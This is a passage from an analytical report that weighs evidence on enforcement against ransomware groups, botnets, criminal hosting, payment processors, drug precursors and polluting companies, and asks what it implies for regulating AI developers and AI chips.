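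Meurs and colleagues conclude that law enforcement significantly disrupts ransomware groups and that displacement is minimal. Their evidence supports the claim about disruption better than the claim about displacement.

### Counting groups instead of actions

The table counts actions, so one group can appear several times. Egregor accounts for two of the seven stops because police arrested some of its affiliates in February 2021 and its site went down six days later. Cl0p and LockBit each account for two of the eight cases in which a group continued. Each of the five sanctions, including the one recorded as a stop, came after the group's last listed victim. DarkSide also counts as a stop, although Meurs and colleagues say elsewhere that it rebranded as BlackMatter. They could not tell whether police or the group itself took down its site.

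Of 13 groups, six continued, three rebranded and four stopped (Egregor, NetWalker, Ragnar Locker and Hive). This counts each group once, leaves out the late sanction and treats DarkSide as a rebrand. Whether Hive stopped is debatable, because its operators said they had sold their software to a new group, Hunters International.

These corrections matter less for the conclusion than the lack of a comparison group. Meurs and colleagues found that the share of cases that ended in a stop differed from zero (p < 0.001), but ransomware groups often close without police action. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that the average ransomware strain lasted 265 days in 2020, 153 days in 2021 and 70 days in 2022. A better test would be whether the targeted groups closed sooner than similar untargeted groups.

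Egregor, NetWalker and Hive listed their last victims on the day police acted against them, and Ragnar Locker did so five days before the operation against it. All four are unlikely to have closed so close to a police operation by chance, so the operations probably ended them. The number of attacks prevented depends on how much longer the groups would have lasted, which nobody knows.

The finding that few groups rebrand is weaker. Groups rebranded in two of 17 cases, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.21), but with so few cases the true share could easily be a quarter or more. The count also leaves out rebrands that nobody announced or detected.

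### Victim counts before and after

Meurs and colleagues also report that, among groups that continued after a police action, the number of victims fell in six cases and rose in three, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). They compared total victims over periods of very different lengths, so the counts partly reflect how early or late the police acted. Cl0p, for example, went from 66 victims to 464 because police made arrests early in its career.

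LockBit listed about 2.7 victims a day from June 2023 until the police operation of February 2024, and about 1.5 a day after it, a fall of a little under half. The data end on 4 March, less than two weeks after the operation, which is too soon to show whether the fall would last. The totals, 1,574 victims listed before the operation and 19 after it, make the fall look larger because they cover periods of very different lengths.

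The study also could not follow affiliates, who can take their skills and stolen passwords to another group, so when a group stops, its affiliates may carry on elsewhere. *Nefilim, Hive ransomware operator given five-year-plus sentence after guilty plea* (Greig, 2026) describes Artem Stryzhak, a Ukrainian living in Barcelona. He attacked companies with Nefilim's software in 2021, paying its administrators 20% of each ransom, and worked with Hive from October 2021 until police closed it in January 2023. A count of leak sites cannot show that the same man carried out attacks for both groups. Spanish police arrested him in 2024, and an American court sentenced him to 70 months in prison.

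### Operation Cronos

LockBit was the largest ransomware group when police acted against it. The UK government held it responsible for 25% of ransomware attacks worldwide in 2023. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, it had 194 affiliates, who used its services to build more than 7,000 attacks between June 2022 and February 2024.

On 19 February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA), the FBI and police from other countries took control of LockBit's systems in Operation Cronos. They had already infiltrated its network, and they obtained its source code and its list of affiliates. The NCA redesigned LockBit's leak site and spent a week publishing what it had learned there. Affiliates who logged in to the control panel found a message, addressed to them personally, saying that police had taken over and might contact them, according to Trend Micro's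 *Unveiling the Fallout*.

Police aimed to destroy trust in LockBit, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026). Victims learned that LockBit did not routinely delete stolen data after they paid. Affiliates learned that police knew who they were, and that up to 114 of them had paid thousands to join but had apparently never received a ransom. LockBit had also claimed to have expelled an affiliate for attacking a children's hospital, but he stayed and built 127 more attacks.

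In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as LockBit's leader and imposed sanctions on him. American prosecutors charged him, and the US State Department offered up to $10 million for information. The US Department of Justice later reported that prosecutors in New Jersey had charged seven LockBit members in total, and that two affiliates had pleaded guilty. Khoroshev was still at large then.

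In Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025), Paul Foster, the head of the NCA's cyber crime unit, says the agency could have concentrated on finding the leader, taking down the site or arresting as many people as possible. He credits the operation's effect to doing all three in sequence and explaining them publicly. He may well be right, but one case is not enough to tell which part mattered most.

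### What became of LockBit

LockBit opened a new leak site five days after the operation, but its business recovered much less. By May 2024 LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%, according to the National Crime Agency. The new site made the group look busier than it was. Trend Micro checked the first 95 victims listed there and found that LockBit had attacked more than two-thirds of them before the operation. Others had recently appeared on the sites of rival groups.

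The agency also reported that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69, but this probably exaggerates the loss. Trend Micro found that LockBit's administrator had removed affiliates who had never brought in a ransom and had started asking new ones for a deposit. If up to 114 of the original affiliates had earned nothing, as few as 80 had ever been productive. The agency's finding that the remaining affiliates were less skilled is therefore more informative than the fall in numbers.

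LockBit's decline lasted. In February 2025 Foster said that Britain had not had a known LockBit attack for more than four months, although the American security company Huntress had begun to see a new version of the software in use. By 22 August 2026 RansomLook's *Lockbit5* page, which tracks the relaunched group, had recorded 336 listings in total and 18 in the previous 30 days. Before the operation, LockBit had about 80 a month. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports figures from the security company Check Point showing that LockBit had fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and dropped out of the ten most active groups.

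LockBit carried out more attacks after the operation, although the National Crime Agency has since written that the operation stopped it from doing so. Still, the fall of roughly three-quarters has lasted two and a half years, a much better result than the booter seizures achieved, even though LockBit's leader was never arrested.

The difference probably lies in what police took away. A booter customer only needs a website that works for ten minutes, but a ransomware affiliate has to trust the group with his identity and his share of the money. A new server does not restore that trust, just as a new shop does not restore a darknet vendor's lost reviews. LockBit's leader had already weakened his own position before the operation by getting banned from two leading criminal forums.

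### Where the affiliates went

No published study follows the 194 affiliates. The best evidence that affiliates move after a police operation comes from LockBit's records from before Cronos. In December 2023 the FBI disrupted ALPHV, then the second-largest group, and LockBit's leader invited ALPHV's affiliates to join him. Trend Micro counted 20 new LockBit affiliates that month, compared with an average of about ten a month over the previous year and a half. The extra ten or so probably came from ALPHV, although the records do not show their previous group.

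ALPHV also shows that a group can survive one operation and still disappear later. Meurs and colleagues recorded it as continuing because it listed 64 victims after the FBI acted. It disappeared in an apparent exit scam in early March 2024, just as their data ended.

After Cronos, security companies described LockBit affiliates joining other groups or working independently. Researchers cited by Pogorelec suggest that those who joined rivals formed new partnerships there and saw no reason to return when LockBit relaunched. This is plausible, but it is an inference from LockBit's weakness and the growth of other groups. If it is right, the operation displaced many affiliates and LockBit lost them permanently.

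Ransomware groups also fragment for reasons other than police disruption. Conti, once among the largest groups, broke up in 2022 after an insider leaked its private messages in a dispute over its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Meurs and colleagues link about a dozen later brands to Conti, including Akira and Black Basta.

### The totals for payments and victims

The number of groups that stop would matter less if the remaining groups took over all their business. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which draws on banks' reports to the US Treasury, records 1,512 ransomware incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023, both the highest on record. In 2024, the year of Operation Cronos, payments fell by a third to $734 million, but incidents fell by only 2% to 1,476.

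FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, notes that the fall followed the operations against ALPHV and LockBit. The Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) calls police action only a potential cause. That caution is justified, because reported incidents also fell by 14% in 2022, then rose by 25% the next year. The figures cover only what banks and similar firms noticed and reported, and they include some payments that victims attempted but did not complete.

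The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports estimates by the tracing company Chainalysis that payments fell from $892 million in 2024 to about $820 million in 2025. The fall may not be real, because Chainalysis raises its estimates as it identifies more of the criminals' wallets. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, almost the same as its first for 2025, which it expects to rise to about $900 million. Payments fell substantially after 2023 and then seem to have levelled off.

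Claimed attacks, however, rose by 50% in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 Check Point counted 2,830 victims on leak sites, the most in any quarter. Comparitech separately counted 2,627, also a record (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Check Point found 117 active groups, up from 91 in the previous quarter, and 42 of them had never claimed a victim before. The ten largest groups' share of victims fell from 71% in the first quarter of 2026 to 49% in the third.

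### How groups can close while attacks continue

These figures are compatible with the closures that Meurs and colleagues found. Closing a group removes a brand, a leak site and perhaps some developers, but the total number of attacks may hardly change if most of its affiliates join another group and newcomers start their own. The flat number of incidents in FinCEN's data for 2024 fits this explanation. How much of the continuing activity was displacement, by former LockBit and ALPHV affiliates, rather than replacement by newcomers cannot be determined from the data.

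Starting out in ransomware has become cheaper, which encourages new criminals to replace those the police stop. The Record cites an estimate that the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. In autumn 2026 Spanish and German police dismantled a group called KillSec and arrested three people, including a suspected operator aged 16.

The rise in listed victims also overstates the rise in attacks. Suppose groups attack 1,000 companies in a year and name the 300 that don't pay on leak sites. If 600 don't pay the next year, the number of names doubles although the number of attacks has not changed. Tim Mitchell of the security company Secureworks made the same point to Computer Weekly. Some groups also inflate their numbers, as LockBit did. The new group DeadLock published most of its victims in a single batch in July 2026, and they seem to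 have been older cases.

Police operations may have prevented attacks even though the totals did not fall. Foster argued in early 2025 that the threat had "plateaued, but not decreased", and that this was good news because it had been growing quickly. He expected it to rise again unless operations continued. The threat has since grown, as he warned, so the plateau now looks temporary.

Police action may have reduced ransom payments more than it reduced attacks. Averages calculated from FinCEN's figures for 2022 to 2024 are $1.1 million per incident for ALPHV and about $715,000 for LockBit, but only about $320,000 for Akira, which had more incidents than either. Losing the two highest-earning brands could therefore reduce payments without reducing attacks, if affiliates moved to groups that collected less. However, not all rivals collected less per incident, since Black Basta averaged about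 $805,000, more than LockBit.

### Other reasons why victims pay less

The fall in payments has possible explanations other than policing, the strongest being that more victims refuse to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's estimates of the share who pay, which fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Together with the 50% rise in claimed attacks, this implies about a third fewer payments in 2025 than in 2024. The total paid hardly changed because the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565. Some groups concentrated on larger victims, and the median would also rise if mainly victims facing small demands stopped paying.

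The fall to 28.8% is so abrupt that inflated claims may explain part of it, since a group that lists an old or invented victim adds to the count of attacks but not to the count of payments. The earlier decline looks more reliable. It began before the operations against ALPHV and LockBit, so those operations cannot have started it.

Chainalysis credits the fall in payments to companies' better response to attacks and pressure from regulators not to pay. Better backups are part of the usual explanation, but the evidence for them is mixed. In Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student*, Meurs says that only about five in 100 organisations in his research could recover from backups, and the other 95 paid. Attackers look for backups and delete them before they lock the files. His cases come from the Netherlands and probably predate most of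 the fall in payments, so backups may have improved since. Backups also don't help a victim whose main fear is the publication of stolen data.

Some victims refuse to pay because of police action. The NCA showed that LockBit kept data after victims paid, which gave later victims a reason to doubt other groups' promises to delete data. Police also give victims keys to unlock their files. The US Department of Justice estimates that an FBI tool saved ALPHV's victims about $99 million in ransoms. Even if all those victims would otherwise have paid in 2024, this would explain only about a quarter of the fall in ransom payments that FinCEN recorded that year. The NCA obtained more than 2,500 keys from LockBit, but nobody has published an estimate of what they saved. Police have also acted against the suppliers of other malicious software that ransomware groups use, notably in Operation Endgame.

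Groups have begun to adapt to both measures. Greg Linares of Huntress told Computer Weekly that some now skip encryption and only threaten to publish stolen files, because security teams tend to catch them when they start locking files. A decryption key does not help victims whose files were never locked. DeadLock keeps its leak site on a blockchain, a record copied across many computers, so police cannot take it down by seizing a single server.

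## Cutting off servers, hosting, payments and raw materials

When police close a ransomware group, its affiliates can join another, but every group still needs infected computers, servers and a way to collect money. An operation against one of these inputs affects everybody who depends on it, including people who have not yet started. It could keep new offenders from replacing old ones, which arrests rarely do, unless another supplier can provide the same thing.

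### Seizing a botnet's command servers

The infected computers in a botnet rely on a command server, which they contact at regular intervals for instructions to send spam, attack a target or install another program. If police seize all the command servers, or divert the computers' requests to their own server (a sinkhole), the operator loses control of the whole network at once. The computers stay infected, though, so the operator can recover the network by regaining contact with them.

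Four well-known operations had different results.

| Botnet | Operation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| GameOver Zeus | June 2014: police and security companies took over its communications, and the US charged its alleged leader | A new version appeared within weeks but stayed much smaller |
| TrickBot | October 2020: Microsoft and partners disabled 94% of its servers | Infections continued until the operators abandoned it in early 2022 |
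| Emotet | January 2021: police seized its servers, then removed the malware from infected computers | Returned after about ten months |
| Qakbot | August 2023: the FBI took control of about 700,000 infected computers and removed the malware | Returned in under four months, on a small scale |

Arrests do not explain the difference, because the leaders stayed free in all four cases. Cleaning the infected computers seems to have helped. The operation against TrickBot left them infected and hardly interrupted the botnet, whereas the operators of Emotet and Qakbot had to start again. Emotet's operators were able to do so because TrickBot's operators installed the new version of Emotet on computers they still controlled.

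GameOver Zeus is the best result of the four, but some of the people around it carried on after the botnet disappeared for good. The US Treasury later said that the leader of the group behind another botnet, Dridex, had worked with the alleged head of GameOver Zeus.

Dridex was one of three operations that Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, followed through police action in late 2015. They used records of downloads by 12 million users of Symantec's security software, sampled one day a week for a year. The three reacted in different ways:

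- Dridex grew. During a 60-day sinkhole operation, it spread through more servers in more countries, at its peak as many as 35. It began to shrink in March 2016, three months after the operation ended, for reasons the data do not reveal.
- Dorkbot barely changed. The number of servers spreading it fell sharply after a seizure in December, but only briefly, and the number had been erratic before.
- Upatre, a program that criminals used to install a banking trojan called Dyre, declined for several weeks after Russian police arrested Dyre's operators. The following April it moved to a different set of servers and internet addresses.

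Ife and colleagues describe the growth of Dridex as defiance, a term criminologists use for offenders who respond to punishment by offending more. That may be right, since American and British police led the operation and Dridex made more use of American and British servers during it. But the download records cover the servers that spread the malware, and police may have targeted only the servers that controlled it, in which case the study did not measure the servers the operation affected. The researchers also had no untargeted botnets for comparison, and they acknowledge that they can only speculate about causes.

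Ife and colleagues also summarise a broader study by Edwards and others (2015), which modelled the spam sent from individual internet providers before and after a series of takedowns. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, which is about how long the effects of the 2022 booter seizures lasted. Takedowns in which police seized equipment had the longest-lasting effects.

### Operation Endgame

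If one botnet can rebuild another, police need to close several at once. They tried this in May 2024 with Operation Endgame, which targeted "droppers", programs used mainly to install other criminals' malware. According to Fortune (2024), police arrested four people, took down more than 100 servers and seized over 2,000 internet domains. Hackread's *Operation Endgame Disrupts SocGholish Malware Infrastructure* lists six networks among the targets, including Trickbot and Bumblebee.

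Both names appear again a year later. Riehle reports in *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* that in May 2025 the authorities took down about 300 servers and 650 domains, issued 20 arrest warrants and seized €3.5 million in cryptocurrency. The seven targets included Trickbot, Bumblebee and Qakbot, which the FBI had already disrupted in 2023. Police lists name software, not people, so they don't show whether the old operators had returned or others were using the same code. Either way, the first operation had not permanently stopped the malware.

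Two later rounds mainly targeted other kinds of malware. In November 2025 police shut down more than 1,000 servers behind three tools that, according to Eurojust's *Authorities continue to protect citizens from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025), had helped infect hundreds of thousands of computers. In June 2026 they acted against StealC, an infostealer (a program that copies passwords from infected computers), and Amadey, which can install further malware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol-Led Operation Endgame Takes Down StealC and Amadey Infostealers* reports that Microsoft linked the two to 140,000 infected computers in the first half of May and disrupted more than 200 of their command servers. The Dutch Police's *Operation Endgame* adds that investigators found more than 20 million stolen logins.

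These numbers measure what police took, not the effect on crime. A better indicator is the price brokers charge ransomware affiliates for access to a victim's network. If Endgame had made access scarce, the price should have risen, but it has fallen by more than two-thirds since 2023, according to the estimate given earlier. The price might have fallen further without the operation, and brokers have other sources of access, such as stolen passwords, which the first two rounds hardly affected. Still, the fall is hard to reconcile with a large effect on supply.

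### McColo and hosts that serve criminals

The sharpest fall in spam on record came from disconnecting McColo, a hosting firm in California. It housed the command servers of six major botnets, as well as fake pharmacies and child abuse images. Complaints to the firm achieved nothing. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that the Washington Post then showed its findings to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both withdrew their service on 11 November 2008. No court or police force was involved in that decision.

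After McColo was disconnected from the internet, Google (2009) reported a 70% fall in spam, and Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spammers, reported a fall of about 60%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some firms counted only messages that had got past earlier filters. McColo briefly reconnected through another provider, and infected computers began sending spam again in the few hours before that provider cut it off. This is good evidence that the disconnection caused the fall, because spam fell when McColo was offline and rose when it reconnected.

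Spam began to rise after two weeks and took four months to return to its old level, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). Google's figures show that by late January spam had grown by 156% from its low point, to about 77% of its level before the disconnection. By the second half of March it was back to 100%. If the recovery was roughly steady, the disconnection prevented about six weeks' worth of the world's spam.

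Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggested that, during the recovery, spammers were building sturdier botnets that each sent less, to avoid exposing another host as a target. This is a guess from the pattern of growth, but if it is right, the next operation of this kind would have had less to disrupt. At a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, Clayton found that the spam remaining after the disconnection was harder to filter, because McColo's customers had been crude spammers. Before the disconnection, the provider could reject up to 900,000 messages on some days just because the addresses did not exist. Afterwards that figure was about 50,000.

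Governments now act against such hosts directly. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian host that had served LockBit affiliates, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam. In July the US imposed sanctions on another Russian host, Aeza Group. In November the US Treasury also sanctioned a British company, saying that Aeza had rebranded and was using the company to keep operating. Sanctions isolate a host more than seizures do, because they also deter companies from selling it equipment and connections. But within months they had displaced Aeza, at least in part.

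### The banks behind counterfeit pills and software

Spam advertising counterfeit pills is only worth sending if customers can pay. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied what happened when brand owners tried to cut off those payments. Every card payment passes through a bank that holds the seller's account, and that bank has to refund customers if the seller disappears. Banks therefore treat sellers of counterfeit pills as high-risk, and typically hold back about 10% of their revenue for three to six months. Few banks want the business, and an earlier study by some of the same researchers found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods it examined.

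McCoy and colleagues compared what sellers lose when each input is cut off. A seller can replace a suspended web address within minutes for a few dollars, but one whose bank closes the account may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue and spend weeks finding another bank. The bank also has much more to lose than a server company abroad, because Visa and MasterCard can fine it or exclude it from their networks. For both reasons, a handful of banks was a stronger chokepoint than thousands of servers.

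The researchers tested this by placing 676 orders over two years with 40 sales programmes, 25 for medicines and 15 for software. The 429 successful orders went through 30 different banks. The researchers then matched the orders to complaints that brand owners had made through the card networks. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

The sellers' later actions are less encouraging. The table shows what happened to the next purchases from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

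| Outcome | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Seller stayed with the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Seller moved to another bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

A complaint made sellers much more likely to change banks but hardly more likely to stop trading. This comparison understates the damage because it ignores the withheld revenue that a seller loses each time and counts only accounts that had already closed. Pharmacies also began demanding identity documents to keep out investigators, and one marketer complained that only about 10% of his orders still went through.

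Software sellers did much worse than pharmacies. In November 2011 one large software company began complaining about every programme that sold copies of its products and every new account those programmes opened. Within weeks a user of a Russian-language forum wrote, with some exaggeration, that all such programmes had closed. Two kept their banks by dropping that company's products and selling counterfeits of other firms' software. A Latvian bank that several programmes used collapsed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons. But the other sellers struggled to find any bank. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the company's persistence, since a bank had no reason to accept a client whose every account would draw complaints.

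The chokepoint weakened as criminals specialised. According to McCoy (2016), in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, independent payment companies were by 2016 offering card processing to sellers of counterfeit electronics and luxury goods. He called their services essential to the sellers' profits. New suppliers had replaced the old ones, and the brand owners' campaign had created the demand for them.

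### PayPal, booters and cryptocurrency

In a similar experiment in 2014, researchers reported booters' PayPal accounts to the company, which investigated and froze them (*Stress Testing the Booters*, 2015). The researchers then monitored 23 booters that had regularly taken PayPal. The average account lasted over a week before the campaign and about three days during it. PayPal was unavailable on these booters 63% of the time, up from 20%, and seven of the 23 closed.

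The study had no comparison group, and booters often shut down anyway, so some of the seven might have closed without the campaign. But one left a message on its front page blaming PayPal for its losses. Most of the survivors turned to Bitcoin and other alternatives, and by their own accounts lost customers. Many booters also kept opening new PayPal accounts although PayPal kept freezing the money in them. The researchers point to this as better evidence that the alternatives were worse, because it would make no sense if Bitcoin had worked just as well.

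Cryptocurrency weakens a payment chokepoint only to the extent that customers are willing to use it. Someone who wants cheap Viagra will probably not open a cryptocurrency account, and McCoy and colleagues found that software sellers who tried Bitcoin had little success. Darknet buyers accept the trouble because they have no other way to buy, and ransomware victims have even less choice. Banks lost most of their leverage over darknet markets and ransomware but kept much of it over businesses that sell to the casual public.

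### Precursor chemicals

The longest record of attempts to cut off an input comes from illegal drugs. Methamphetamine is made from precursors, chemicals that also have legal uses, mostly in cold medicines. In mid-1995 US authorities closed two suppliers that had provided more than half of the precursors American producers used. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) tracked the effects in California.

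| Measure | Immediate change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its old level in 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | Close to its old level within 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | −50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Treatment admissions | −35% | Close to their old level within 18 months |
| Use among people arrested | −55% | |
| Arrests for serious methamphetamine offences | −50% | Close to their old level within 18 months |

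Judged by price alone, the operation would seem to have worked for only four months, but users were getting weaker drugs for much longer. Few operations described so far reduced total activity this much for this long. But it did not measurably reduce property or violent crime, and the expectation that it would had been one of the usual arguments for such operations.

Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 laws and operations to control precursor chemicals. They judged 14 effective, with effects lasting from months to seven years, and 23 ineffective. The ineffective ones targeted chemicals that producers weren't using, concentrated on small producers, or left suppliers able to find other sources or routes.

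The review probably counts too many successes. It lists the closure of the two suppliers and a federal law from the same year separately, but the studies of the two events report almost the same falls in California. Arrests fell by 50% in one study and 51% in the other, and hospital admissions by 50% and 48%. Both studies most likely measured the same drop. The review also found a high risk that other events had affected the results in seven of the studies.

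Between 2004 and 2006 American states restricted the sale of cold medicines that people used to make methamphetamine at home. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimated that this cut the number of laboratories by 36%, but consumption did not change. Later work cited by Giommoni and colleagues found that the restrictions more than doubled the cost of producing the drug in the United States, but imports from Mexico replaced the lost supply and cancelled 62–83% of the effect on the price. Having fewer home laboratories is still a benefit, because such laboratories catch fire and contaminate houses.

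The cleanest comparison is cocaine, whose refiners need an oxidising agent, usually potassium permanganate. The US began controlling sales of potassium permanganate in 1989. The price of cocaine rose by 36%, and supply stayed lower for one or two years. In the early 2000s American production and exports of a close substitute, sodium permanganate, rose sharply. The US began controlling that too in 2006, after which the price of cocaine doubled and the number of Americans who had used it in the past month fell by 29%. Use had hardly recovered eight years later.

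Closing off the substitute seems to have turned a short-lived effect into a lasting one. But Mexico began its military campaign against drug traffickers in December 2006, and Colombia was seizing much more cocaine in the same period, so the chemical control probably explains only part of the lasting effect.

### A pattern to test

Across these cases, the effect of cutting off an input seems to last longer when few suppliers can provide it and a substitute takes longer to build.

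| Input | What a replacement required | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Booter domains, 2022 | A new domain, in hours | About 6 weeks |
| McColo's hosting, 2008 | Another host, and botnets that could reach it | 4 months |
| Methamphetamine precursors, 1995 | New bulk suppliers of a controlled chemical | 4 months for price, about 18 for purity and use |
| Banks for counterfeit software, 2011 | A bank willing to risk fines, in weeks at best | Still visible when the data ended, about 8 months later |
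| Sodium permanganate, 2006 | Another oxidising agent, with the two main ones controlled | At least 5 years, partly for other reasons |

Whether an input is a chokepoint depends on how many suppliers could provide it, not how many currently do. Spammers had concentrated on McColo because it was convenient, but plenty of other hosts could take its place. Similarly, a count of suppliers within the United States would have missed the Mexican producers who replaced American home laboratories. If most offenders use the same provider, that provider is a good target for a single operation, but the offenders may be able to move to another.

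Persistent enforcement may matter as much as the scarcity of the service being cut off. The software company that pursued every new account got better results than the pharmaceutical brands, whose complaints were more scattered, although the sellers in both cases depended on a similar set of banks. Qakbot and Trickbot, by contrast, had a year or more to rebuild between operations against them.

The table is weak evidence in one respect, because it is easy to conclude in hindsight that an input that took long to replace was hard to replace. A proper test would estimate the number of possible suppliers and the time needed to build a substitute before an operation, then compare those estimates with the recovery. Only the payment research came close, because the researchers identified the banks as the weak point in 2011, before the campaigns they went on to measure. AI chips would be a demanding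 test of the same kind, since very few companies can make the most advanced ones and a new factory takes years to build.

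## Inspections, fines and shutdown orders against companies

Most AI developers are more like the banks that took payments for counterfeit pills than the people who sold them, because a regulator can find them and they have something to lose. The closest evidence on how they would respond to enforcement comes from companies that pollute, mislead investors or neglect their workers' safety.

### Single measures and combinations

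In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 studies of legal measures against corporate crime, though many reported too little data to use. They sorted the measures into laws, punishments such as fines and prosecutions, regulatory policy (mainly inspections and their budgets) and combinations of these, and separated the effects on individual managers, companies and geographic areas. Of the 25 average effects they calculated, 16 pointed towards deterrence, but only four of those were statistically significant.

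The table shows results for companies from studies that correlated the amount of enforcement with the amount of offending at one point in time. A positive number means that more enforcement went with less offending.

| Measure | Estimates | Average correlation | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishments | 10 | 0.083 | No |
| Regulatory policy | 18 | −0.061 | No |
| Combinations | 6 | 0.114 | Yes |

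The negative figure for regulatory policy probably doesn't mean that inspections cause offending. Agencies inspect the companies they suspect, and inspectors find violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden, so inspections and recorded violations rise together. Eight other studies, which compared groups of companies, found a large deterrent effect of regulatory policy. Simpson and colleagues conjecture another explanation, that heavy regulation provokes some companies to defy it.

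Combined measures were the only category with a consistent effect on both companies and managers. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.114 accounts for about 1% of the differences in offending between companies. The studies in this category merged several measures into one score, for example by adding managers' estimates of the risk of prosecution to their estimates of the risk of inspection, and did not test whether the measures reinforce each other. Averaging several imprecise answers gives a more reliable score than any single answer, so a merged score could predict offending better even if the measures did not reinforce each other.

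*What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) repeated the exercise with 80 effects from 58 studies and again found that only combinations of measures worked consistently. Schell-Busey had worked on the first review, and the two draw on much of the same research, so the second does not independently confirm the first. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016), an essay published in reply, notes that the finding leaves open which measures to combine and how to mix punishment with persuasion.

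The review is a poor guide to what large penalties would do, because the studies mostly measured weak enforcement. Simpson and colleagues point out that companies usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm caused. Studies with weaker designs also found stronger deterrence, which suggests that the true average effects are even smaller. The most useful result may be that regulatory policy seemed to deter managers, although only four estimates support this. Simpson and colleagues suggest that a manager may know the inspector personally and can lose their job over a failure, whereas a large company is slow to react.

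### Inspections and fines for pollution

The evidence is much firmer for pollution, where factories must measure and report what they discharge and researchers can follow the same plant over many years. Gray and Shimshack (2011), in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*, reviewed this research, most of it American. They concluded that inspections and penalties reduce both later violations and emissions, at the targeted plant and at others. The fall in emissions matters because a company can sometimes cut its violations by improving only its paperwork.

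A 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills by Shimshack and Michael Ward found that one additional fine reduced the rate of violations across the whole state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of the effect came from the regulator's reputation, as other mills learned that it was willing to fine. Non-monetary sanctions, such as warning letters, had no detectable effect. The mills reported their own discharges, so some of the drop may reflect changes in what they reported, though inspectors could check their reports.

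Environmental fines work even though they are small compared with the cost of compliance. According to The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), the US Environmental Protection Agency carried out 19,000 inspections in the 2011 fiscal year. Its enforcement actions required companies to invest about $19 billion in pollution control and pay $168 million in fines. At a 5% cost of capital, delaying that investment by one year would have saved the companies about $950 million, more than five times the fines, so a company that cared only about money would have waited to be inspected.

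In the 1980s, the economist Winston Harrington observed that most American plants obeyed pollution rules most of the time, even though inspections were rare and fines were low. Part of the explanation is that regulators return more often to plants with a bad record, so a first violation brings more inspections as well as a fine. Companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and neighbours. Calculations based on fines alone therefore underestimate how many companies will comply, though nobody knows whether the margin is the same in other industries.

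### What one press release achieved

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) measures one of these other costs, bad publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began to issue a press release whenever the penalty after an inspection passed a threshold, $40,000 or $45,000 depending on the region. Where the threshold was $40,000, a company with a penalty of $39,000 was probably much like one with a penalty of $41,000, but only the second appeared in the local news. The paper compares what happened afterwards at other nearby workplaces in the same industry when a penalty fell just above or just below the threshold.

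Other companies within five kilometres of a publicised company had 73% fewer violations. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) gives smaller reductions over larger areas, about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within 50. Injuries also fell, so the companies had not just become better at hiding hazards from inspectors.

Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to reduce violations as much as one press release did. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains the method. In the three years after a typical release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometres, and violations there fell by 30%. An earlier study had found that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. The release therefore had about 30/48 of the effect of 311 inspections, which is equivalent to 194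 inspections with these rounded figures. The comparison depends on the 48% figure, which comes from different data, but even half of 210 inspections would be a remarkable effect for one press release.

Employers seem to have feared their workers more than the regulator. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer one week after OSHA publicised its violations, and that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine. Few AI companies have unions, but they do have researchers whom rivals would gladly hire and business customers who can switch suppliers. It is unknown whether these researchers and customers would react to a safety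 violation as unionised factory workers did.

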